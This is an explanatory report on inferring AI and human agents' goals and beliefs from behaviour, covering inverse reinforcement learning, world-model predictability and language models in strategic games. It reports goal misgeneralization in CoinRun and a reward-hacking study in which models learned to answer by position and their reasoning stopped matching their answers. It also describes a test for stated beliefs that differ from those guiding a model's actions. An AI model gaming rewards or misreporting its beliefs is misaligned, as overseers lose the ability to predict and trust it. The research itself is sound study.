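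Someone observing an agent's behaviour over time has to infer its rewards, its beliefs about what its acts will lead to, and its *discount factor*, which measures how much it cares about the future. Choices alone can't determine all of these. Even with only two situations and two acts, the observer can measure just two numbers, the probability of the first act in each situation, but has to infer nine: four rewards, four probabilities the agent assigns to where each act leads in each situation, and the discount factor.

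Desires that merely restate an agent's behaviour always fit it, but they are nearly useless as an explanation. Suppose Bob hunts stag on 90% of mornings and hare on the rest, and his choice doesn't affect what he can do later. The usual model of noisy choice reproduces his record exactly if hunting stag has a reward of log 0.9 and hunting hare has a reward of log 0.1. But these rewards only restate how often he chose each, so they don't help predict what he would do if hares became more valuable.

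#### When beliefs are known

Researchers usually assume that they know either an agent's beliefs or its desires, and infer the other from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that the server's reward was winning the game. With some further restrictions, they could then infer how servers believed the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. Economists more often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and infer rewards from behaviour.

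Even if the observer knows the agent's beliefs and its discount factor exactly, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Take any function *h* that gives a number to each situation. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for doing *a* in situation *s*, β is the discount factor, and *s*′ is the next situation, then the reward

*r*(*s*, *a*) + β · (expected value of *h*(*s*′)) − *h*(*s*)

leads to the same choices. Researchers call this change *potential-based reward shaping*.

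Say Bob lives at a camp. Each morning there, he either stays or sets out for the forest. If he sets out, he spends the next morning hunting and is back at the camp the morning after. His discount factor is 0.9, so a reward tomorrow is worth 90% of the same reward today. Here are two possible sets of rewards, the second made from the first with *h* = 10 in the forest and 0 at the camp:

| | Bob who likes hunting | Bob who likes setting out |
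|---|---|---|
| **Stay at camp** | 1 | 1 |
| **Set out** | 0 | 9 |
| **Hunt in the forest** | 5 | −5 |

Setting out and then hunting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the Bob who likes hunting and 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the other Bob. Two mornings at the camp are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to either of them, so both set out whenever they can, and no one can tell them apart by their movements.

A flood washes away the path, and both men know that anyone who sets out will just end up back at the camp. The Bob who likes hunting gets 0 for setting out and 1 for staying, so he stays. The other Bob gets 9 for setting out, so he sets out every morning. The record from before the flood fits both men equally well. Most people would bet on the first Bob because, from what they know about people in general, someone who loves setting out for a hunt he hates seems very odd.

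*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that, when the observer knows the agent's world and discount factor, behaviour determines the reward only up to changes of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and acts, and adds that an observer also can't learn the rewards for cases the agent's behaviour never reaches.

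#### Ways round the problem

An observer who already knows the reward for one act in every situation can work out the rewards for the other acts. A study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, assumed that readers get zero reward once they stop reading. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous". A model with a wrong assumption can fit every past choice perfectly and still mispredict what the agent will do in new conditions.

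Watching the agent in more than one environment is safer. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, apart from an added constant, if acts have sufficiently different effects in the two. In the example, seeing Bob on one morning after the flood would rule out one of the two explanations. Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, so an observer can rely on them without knowing which function is right.

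Finding a reward that still applies in new conditions can be worth the effort. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant". A system trained to imitate an expert's movements failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs. A method designed to recover a reward that doesn't depend on how the body works let the ant learn a new, crawling gait. However, the method's guarantee holds only under strict conditions. For example, the reward must depend only on the situation, not on the act.

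Mistakes about an agent's beliefs can also lead to mistakes about its rewards. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, points out that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, a model in which she knows which roads are open will assign a low reward to crossing the bridge. It will then predict that she will keep avoiding the bridge even after she learns that it is open.

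Inference is even harder when the agent is still learning, because some of its actions are mistakes that it will soon stop making. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study whether an observer can infer such an agent's reward by watching it. They prove that a method works for some kinds of learner and that no guarantee is possible for others.

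### Known goals and unknown world models

Bellot and colleagues consider the reverse problem, in which an observer knows what an AI system is trying to maximise and wants to predict what it will do when conditions change. She may still be unable to, because she doesn't know what the system believes.

Their agent has a *world model*, an internal account of what its actions would cause, and it takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer cannot see the model. She sees only the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results, with utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Three definitions state what she can hope for:

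- An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of every decision there are correct, so that its probabilities match the real ones.
- An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision would not be the best one under any world model that fits what she has seen.
- An agent is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out every decision except one.

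Grounding is a strong assumption, although a system trained for long enough in one environment might come close to satisfying it. The observer must also have seen the results of every decision. If the agent always did the same thing, she would not have enough evidence.

#### The first theorem

Suppose somebody intervenes to fix a variable *Z* at the value *z*. The observer wants to rule out decision *e*, for an agent that sees context *c*, by comparing it with another decision *d*. From the original environment she can calculate three quantities for each decision, shown here for *d*:

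- *s*(*d*), the probability that the context is *c* and *Z* already equals *z*
- *t*(*d*), the probability that *Z* has some other value
- *m*(*d*), the average utility when the context is *c* and *Z* equals *z*

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues is that a grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions *d* and *e*,

*m*(*d*) · *s*(*d*) / [*s*(*d*) + *t*(*d*)] > [*m*(*e*) · *s*(*e*) + *t*(*e*)] / [*s*(*e*) + *t*(*e*)].

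The left side is the lowest value the agent could expect from *d*, and the right side is the highest it could expect from *e*. Where *Z* already had the value *z*, the intervention changes nothing, and the agent's beliefs stay the same. The observer knows nothing about what the agent expects in the other cases, so she assumes the worst for *d* and the best for *e*. If the left side is still larger, the agent will not choose *e*. Otherwise, some world model that fits all the data makes *e* at least as good as *d*. Strong predictability requires a single decision *d* that beats every alternative in this way.

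The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common. Suppose there are two treatments, ignoring the context, and 90% of patients already had *Z* = *z*. Among those patients, one treatment worked for 80% and the other for 50%. After the intervention, the better treatment is worth at least 0.72 and the other at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the observer can rule the other one out. If only 60% of patients had *Z* = *z*, these bounds would be 0.48 and 0.7, and she could not rule it out.

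#### Two models that disagree about a treatment

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, whom neither the system nor the observer can tell apart. Types 1 and 4 have blood pressure at level 1, and the other types have it at level 2. The system has learned the effects of both treatments perfectly, including how they vary with blood pressure. It prescribes A because A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%.

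Now the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everybody's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type before the change, and then after it according to two different world models:

| Patient type | Before | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already at level 1) | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | neither | B |
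| 3 | B | A | B |
| 4 (already at level 1) | both | both | both |
| 5 | neither | A | B |
| **A works for** | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| **B works for** | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Both models fit everything the system has observed or done. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because the second drug doesn't change those patients' blood pressure. Their predictions differ for the other three types, whom nobody has observed at level 1. A system with model 1 will keep prescribing A, and a system with model 2 will switch to B.

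The theorem gives the limits. With the second drug, A must work for at least the 40% of patients in types 1 and 4, while B could work for up to 80%, which is everyone except type 1. The system's preference for A over B, measured as the difference in expected utility, is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. B must work for at least the 20% in type 4, while A could work for everyone, so the preference for B over A is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. An observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these lower limits were above zero. (Model 2 reaches the limit of −0.4. Model 1 puts B only 0.6 behind A, but another model that fits the data puts it 0.8 behind.)

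The observer in this example knows exactly what the system wants, which is for the treatment to work. She is uncertain only about its beliefs, yet she can't predict its choice at all. So knowing only an agent's desires can be as little use for predicting its choices as knowing only its beliefs.

The limits allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange. A predictor who thought some models more likely, perhaps because they were simpler, could still give each treatment a sensible probability. But she could not check those probabilities against the system's past behaviour, since all the models explain it equally well.

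#### Other changes and weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also consider other kinds of change. If the agent has also learned the correct effects of its decisions in further environments, where somebody has already fixed some of the same variables, the limits become tighter. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, she cannot rule anything out. Knowing how common each level will be helps a little. In their example, the system moves to older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1, up from 40%.

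They also relax the assumptions about the agent. It may be only approximately grounded, so that its probabilities are slightly wrong. It may ignore small differences in utility, in which case the observer can rule out a decision only if another beats it by some minimum margin. It may also have learned to pursue a *proxy*, a goal related but not identical to the one its designers measure. For the medical system, they suppose that when the measured result is good, it is also good by the system's own standard at least 90% of the time.

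| Situation | Lower limit on preference for A over B | Lower limit on preference for B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug, fully grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Second drug, probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Second drug, proxy goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, fully grounded | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unspecified change | −1 | −1 |

A limit of −1 means the observer has learned nothing, because utility runs from 0 to 1. With a proxy goal, both limits fall to −1 if she knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured result. She is then uncertain about the system's desires as well as its beliefs.

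The observer can exclude many world models if she also knows something about which variables affect which. For example, she might know that no hidden cause links blood pressure and recovery once she accounts for a certain third variable.

Bellot and colleagues also ask what behaviour reveals about an agent's view of its own decisions. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have turned out equally well had the person belonged to a different group. An observer can never show from the agent's behaviour that the agent believes its decision is unfair in this sense, or even that it believes the decision is nearly fair. The observer can more easily limit what the agent might believe about harm. Before the second drug arrives, A fails for 40% of patients, so the system cannot believe that more than 40% would have done better with B.

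### A test with assigned motives and moral codes

The theoretical results don't establish how often the awkward cases occur. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule measured how well a classifier could recover aims they had assigned to an agent. They told a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters exploring a dungeon, each with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". After filtering, they had 10,338 episodes containing about 1.2 million steps, and they trained neural networks to identify the character from its actions.

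The networks identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, but the best of them identified the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

The belief systems Starace and Soule used were the moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". These describe what a character values and how it regards rules, not how likely it thinks anything is. In the terms of this report, the study therefore compared two kinds of desire. It found that a simple goal is much easier to recover than a moral outlook, which doesn't show that desires are easier to infer than beliefs.

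Their explanation is that many outlooks lead to the same act. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, because the rules require it, or in the hope of a favour. Fewer outlooks lead to betrayal, and the networks did identify evil characters more often (43% on average) than good ones (about 31%).

The dungeon also made motivations easy to infer. For example, the scoring rules gave a wealth-seeking character full marks for taking a heavy golden idol and a character in a hurry full marks for leaving it. Starace and Soule kept only episodes in which the character acted in line with its profile at least 70% of the time by such rules. The networks also saw the questions that characters asked, and a question about a sceptre's value largely reveals the character's motivation. The test would have been harder if every character had a reason to pick up gold, whether to keep it or to buy safe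 passage.

Raising the share of the dungeon devoted to moral choices from 30% to 81% increased the accuracy of one type of network only from 19% to 23%. The low accuracy may also be partly due to the labels. One "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities and still scored 0.9 out of 1 for acting in character. Starace and Soule suspect that the model's safety training made its villains milder.

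The near-perfect result for motivations did not carry over to other language models. Starace and Soule gave the same networks, without retraining them, the behaviour of three other models playing the same characters:

| Model playing the characters | Motivation correct | Moral alignment correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
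| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

These networks had apparently learned more about how one model expresses a desire for wealth or safety than about how such desires affect choices in general. For the largest model, they labelled 99% of the episodes "lawful good". Networks trained separately on each model might have done better.

### Asking the agent

When two explanations fit the records equally well, more records of the same kind can't show which is right. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records, but the agent prefers a different act in each. Any method that relies only on the records must give its answers with the same probabilities in both worlds. If it is right 70% of the time in one, it can be right at most 30% of the time in the other. Whatever the percentages, it is wrong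 at least half the time in at least one world. An experiment or a reliable statement by the agent could distinguish the two worlds.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a method for language models that detects some unreliable statements of belief without knowing what the agent wants. The paper assumes that an agent's situation affects its choice only through its belief, though the choice may be noisy. Once we know the agent's belief, also knowing its actual situation should therefore not help us predict its choice.

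Suppose an assistant decides each morning whether to pack an umbrella for its owner. On 100 mornings it states that the chance of rain is 60%, and it rains on 60 of those days. If it acts on that belief, it should pack the umbrella on about the same proportion of wet days as dry days, however much it values keeping its owner dry. If it instead packed the umbrella on 57 of the 60 wet days and only 2 of the 40 dry ones, it must have been acting on better information than it reported, because no utility function could explain that pattern given the stated belief. Passing this test doesn't show that the assistant reported its beliefs accurately, since an assistant that packed the umbrella every day would pass whatever probabilities it stated.

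## Trained agents as players

The developers of a trained agent, meaning an AI system that learned its behaviour from data or reward, know which reward they trained it on. This seems to give someone predicting the agent an advantage over someone watching Bob. But she may still have to infer what the agent wants, because it may have learned to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward.

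### The reward and the learned goal

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents that earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but ran to the right-hand end and missed the coin.

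An agent that wanted coins and an agent that wanted to reach the end would have earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour either desire. A belief–desire model that treated the reward as the agent's desire would have predicted that the agent would go to the coin. A forecast based only on the fact that the agent always ended up at the right would have been more accurate. In Qi and Vul's tournaments, past acts predicted choices poorly when the game changed, but the goal-based players did have the kind of goal that the modelling player was looking for.

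The agents missed the coin less often when its position had varied more often in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. An observer who knows how varied the training was can therefore judge roughly how far to trust the reward as a guide to the agent's goal.

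*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that training in such an environment can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt had already shown that an agent that performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works, but their proof takes the agent's goal as given. So an observer might be confident about an agent's world model and still not know its goal, which is the reverse of the observer's position in Bellot and colleagues' hospital example.

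Something similar happens in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but the correct answer was always A. The models learned to choose by position, and the habit carried over to kinds of questions that were not in the training data. After training, the models' written reasoning also no longer reliably matched the answers they selected, so a predictor could not rely on it to anticipate their choices.

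### Do language models act on their own predictions?

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found a gap between what a model could predict and what it did. The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One of their games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events:

| | Football | Ballet |
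|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. The researchers therefore paired GPT-4, which preferred football, with a simple program that alternated between the two events, starting with football. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds. It matched the program in five and earned 50 points, whereas taking turns would have earned it 85.

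GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move as well as play, its predictions were correct from round 5. When it only had to predict the next move of one of two other players, its predictions were correct from round 3. When the researchers told it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it alternated from round 5 and matched its partner in 80% of rounds, which would earn it 71 points if it chose football in the first four rounds.

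The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the instruction to predict first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the version that predicted first and scored about 0.7 points more per round. Their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma were about the same with both versions.

Without that instruction, GPT-4's choices were not best responses to the predictions it could make. A belief–desire model that combined those predictions with the points would have forecast that GPT-4 would take turns, while a forecast based on its past choices would have correctly predicted football. One possible explanation is that, like some of the people in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment, GPT-4 formed no expectation until it was asked for one.

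#### Newer models

Asking newer models to predict their opponent's move before choosing their own does not reliably help them. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play matching pennies, presented as hide-and-seek. The seeker wins a point if the two players' choices match, and the hider wins a point if they differ. The opponents were programs with known rules, so the researchers could check a model's predictions against the true probabilities. In one version, the model had to describe the opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next move and name the best reply before choosing. The table shows how this changed the model's score over 50 rounds, with 95% confidence intervals.

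| Model | Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Models how its opponent learns | +1.7 (−1.2 to 4.5) | +9.0 (3.9 to 14.1) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Models how its opponent learns | +2.1 (−1.0 to 5.4) | −1.0 (−6.9 to 5.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Repeats wins, switches after losses | −26.8 (−30.4 to −22.9) | −31.9 (−34.0 to −29.6) |

GPT-5.4 clearly improved only as the hider. Qwen2.5, an older model, did far worse against an opponent that should be easy to predict. The Qwen figures are less reliable than GPT-5.4's because the runs being compared also differed in other ways, and one version of the hider's instructions was ambiguous.

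Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 recorded matches and asked it what the opponent believed about the other player's next act and, separately, how likely the opponent was to choose each act. GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant answer of 50% (a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.013). Having to estimate those beliefs made no clear difference to its predictions of the opponent's choices.

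When the researchers told GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief, however, it chose the best act in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 of 54 without it. The rules already showed what the opponent wanted, so GPT-5.4 then had both parts of a belief–desire model. The test used only six matches, but the improvement was large. It suggests that GPT-5.4 is much better at using such a model than at working out the beliefs to put into it.

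#### What a model represents and what it does

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs inside the models. Three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played repeated two-action games against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained *probes*, simple formulas that estimate the opponent's probabilities from a model's internal activity just before it chooses.

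In about 95% of games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, these best responses would have captured 96% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. Llama's own play got only about a third of the way from random to optimal.

These estimates may not be the models' beliefs. The researchers trained the probes on the true answers, so the probes show what information is available inside a model, not whether the model uses it. A formula given only the opponent's past acts was almost as accurate, so the result may mostly show that the models would have done better by counting acts, as in fictitious play. But Sobotka and colleagues found the same gap without a probe, using probabilities the models stated in words. The models also had to answer with a single letter, and might have used their information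 better if they could have reasoned first.

The researchers tested whether the represented information affects choices by altering the models' internal activity to suggest a different opponent. Choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Putting the estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices more, but did not consistently earn them more points.

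How closely an agent's actions follow its stated beliefs also depends on the game. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), the setup that did best overall chose a best response to its own stated belief 42–47% of the time in versions of Liar's Dice, compared with 12% for random choice. In a board game called Dark Hex, it did so 35% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

Those tests assume that the model wants to win. *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* (Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, 2026) used prompts based on beliefs, desires and intentions in a game where the winner names the number closest to a set fraction of the average of all the numbers named. The models' answers revealed inconsistencies that the researchers could not have found from poor play alone.

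*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* instead uses the test from the umbrella example, which assumes nothing about what the model wants. Its researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. Every model failed the test on all four sets of patients, because its diagnosis contained information about the patient that its stated probability left out. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4. For the two stronger models, stated beliefs were a fairly good summary of what guided their decisions, at least when there was no opponent.

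### Running the model itself

A predictor with access to a language model can run the model on the prompt it will receive and observe its choice. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) queried six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, thousands of times in Goeree and Holt's lopsided matching pennies. (The economist Joshua Foster is not the Foster of Foster and Young.)

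When the row player's prize for matching on Top was eight times the base prize, as in Goeree and Holt's 320-cent version, the models chose Top 95–99.7% of the time if they could reason first. People had chosen it 96% of the time, and in equilibrium players would choose it 50% of the time. An ordinary belief–desire model predicts the models' choices well. Top pays more on average if the column player is more than 12.5% likely to choose Left. GPT-6 Luna, for example, chose Left 23% of the time as the column player, so with a base prize of $10, Top pays an average of about $26 against Luna and Bottom about $18.

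When the large prize was only twice the base prize, the game was symmetric, and a row player with no idea what to expect would be indifferent between the two actions. Nearly every reply chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. Because Foster had varied the order, the models chose Top about half the time on average, as in equilibrium, but without randomizing. A forecaster who knew about this tie-breaking habit would be right at least 96% of the time, while one who knew only the models' payoffs, and that they thought their opponent equally likely to take either action, could only guess. An opponent who knew about the habit could win nearly every round.

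Running the model would also reveal the habit, if the predictor used exactly the right prompt. When the large prize was four or eight times the base prize, Gemma 4 gave the same answer in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 versions of the row player's prompt, so a single run would usually have been enough. But small changes to the prompt can greatly affect the choice. When Nemotron, another of the six models, had to answer immediately, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often if the action was labelled Z than if it was labelled W.

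Foster also told the models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities, and none could do this reliably unaided. With a random-number tool, they came much closer to the stated probabilities, but most remained exploitable in the game.

Results for one model may also be weak evidence about its successor. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between generations of models as well as between companies.

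### Building a predictor

A predictor often cannot run the agent it is trying to predict and has only a record of what that agent did. Since 2018, researchers have tried several ways of building systems that predict from such records.

#### Learning from many agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the actions of agents moving around small grids. One part of the network summarised an agent's character from its past episodes, another summarised its current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict its next action. ToMnet was not given the agents' reward functions, but it learned to predict which objects they would go for and to account for agents' false beliefs about where things were.

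ToMnet's forecasts depended on the agents it had trained on. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities. If an agent has been seen to move left once, the ideal forecast that it will move left again is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), where α describes how random agents in its population tend to be. If most agents nearly always repeat a single move of their own (α = 0.01), the forecast is 96%. If they are much more random (α = 3), it is 25%. ToMnet learned to make forecasts close to these ideal ones, but a network that had trained on the first population would be far too confident about an agent from the second. When ToMnet trained on a mixture of populations, it learned to take account of which one an agent probably came from.

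Predictors based on language models can have the same weakness. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict its opponents' actions in hide-and-seek. When the prompt stated the opponent's type and settings, training cut the mean squared error from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for always predicting 50%. On a new set of matches, the error was 0.012 with this information and 0.052 without it. They then trained the model further with the information missing from half the examples, which reduced the error without it to 0.034. Further training with the information always present reduced that error only to 0.049. Training on the mixed examples improved predictions for opponents that model other players but worsened them for the simplest learner.

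#### Using one's own policy

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Raileanu and colleagues had an agent infer another agent's goal by finding which goal would make its own policy choose the action the other had just taken. Suppose Ann is such an agent in the coin game, and she and Bob both expect Carol to show heads. Ann shows heads 90% of the time when she wants a match and 10% when she wants a mismatch. If she initially thinks Bob is equally likely to want either, and then sees him show heads, she should be 90% confident that he wants a match.

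This method is close to simulation, but it infers the target's desires instead of assuming they match the predictor's. Like simulation, it can fail when the target makes decisions differently from the predictor. If Bob always chooses the first action on a list, Ann will attribute to him whatever goal would have led *her* to make those choices.

#### Explicit beliefs and goals

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build belief–desire models automatically. In one example, Kavya, a florist who wants to make a beautiful bouquet, sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh.

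1. AutoToM takes the observable facts from the story and proposes a minimal model, which here contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes.
2. The language model suggests a few possibilities for each unknown and estimates how likely each would be, given the others. Bayes' rule then gives an answer, which here is 50%, because the story doesn't say whether Kavya noticed the damage.
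3. AutoToM scores the model by how certain its answer is, minus a small penalty for each mental variable. If the score is too low, it adds another variable or looks further back in the story. Here it adds what Kavya does and what she wants.

Suppose AutoToM starts with a 50% probability that Kavya, a florist, thinks her roses are fresh. If a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would use the roses 95% of the time when she thought they were fresh and 5% of the time when she thought they were damaged, then seeing Kavya use them raises that probability to 95%. Her action is evidence about her belief only because AutoToM also models what she wants.

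With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM answered 81% of questions correctly across five sets of tests, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. The conference version of *AutoToM* reports that the method also did better than large reasoning models. It adapts to new material better than some earlier methods. BIP-ALM, which uses a mental model whose structure researchers fixed in advance, scored 77% on one set of tests but only 34% on another that involved several people. AutoToM scored 76% and 81% on the same two sets. Its errors include suggesting irrelevant possibilities and leaving out a mental state that matters.

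Keeping track of the facts may be as important as reasoning about minds. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer method, PDDL-MIND, that uses a symbolic program to check each step of a story. It scored 88.3% and 88.8% on two sets of tests, compared with 83.0% and 81.4% for AutoToM. Without the checking, it fell below AutoToM, to 77.4% and 79.6%.

Most questions in these tests are about what people in stories think or want, and a model can answer them correctly and still forecast behaviour wrongly. *DialToM* (2026) cites two other sets of tests on which leading language models could identify a character's mental state but did not use it properly when predicting behaviour.

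None of these papers compares all the prediction methods on the same trained agents. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) explains why explicit models remain attractive even though networks can learn directly from behaviour. When beliefs and desires are separate variables, a predictor can change one and predict the effect. This helps when a trained agent enters a new setting, but only if the predictor attributes the right goal to the agent. Someone who modelled the CoinRun agent as wanting the coin would have made a precise but wrong prediction.

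### Agents that have never met

Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices when agents have to coordinate. Researchers who study *zero-shot coordination* train agents separately and then have them cooperate the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

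The usual way to train an agent for such a game is *self-play*, in which it plays with copies of itself. The agent will probably settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. But another agent, trained the same way for the same reward, may settle on a different lever. If each of the nine is equally likely, the two agents match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Each agent makes the best choice given what it learned to expect of its partner. Someone who knows the game, the reward and the training method still cannot predict which of the nine levers an agent will pull.

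The nine levers are *symmetric*, because swapping any two of them leaves the game unchanged. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of them by chance. The 2020 paper proposes a training method, *other-play*, that prevents this by relabelling the symmetric options separately for each player. An agent that always pulls "lever 4" now has a partner for whom that label may refer to any of the nine, so it averages only 0.11 in training as well. Relabelling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever, because no other lever gives the same reward. Agents trained this way therefore learn to pull it, and can expect to earn 0.9 with a stranger trained the same way. The predictor can work out what these agents will do from the game and the training method.

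In some games, other-play also leaves rules tied for best. Suppose Ann and Bob play the two-button game from earlier twice, earning a dollar for each match, and can see what happened in the first round. If they match in round one, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching buttons. Relabelling the buttons changes neither rule, so agents could learn either. If agents choose at random in round one and after a mismatch, two with the same rule earn an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 dollars. If one repeats and the other switches, they never match in round two after matching in round one, so they average only 0.75 dollars.

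Treutlein and colleagues identified this problem in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). They proved that agents using other-play can coordinate optimally if they also share a procedure for choosing between tied solutions. This answer did not satisfy them because the research was meant to show how agents could manage without such arbitrary agreements.

*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid conventions fail to coordinate with partners that rely on them. For example, a self-play agent that always pulls lever 4 will never match an other-play agent that pulls the 0.9 lever. When every option is symmetric, removing conventions leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore lets agents use what they are both attending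 to, which works much like one of Schelling's focal points.

Language models differ in how well they coordinate, even though they have often learned from much the same text and might be expected to share conventions. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Foster's results suggest that the presentation of the game could matter as much as the model. If two copies of Gemma 4 played the two-button game and kept their habit of choosing the first option listed, they would always match when their prompts listed the buttons in the same order and never when the orders differed.
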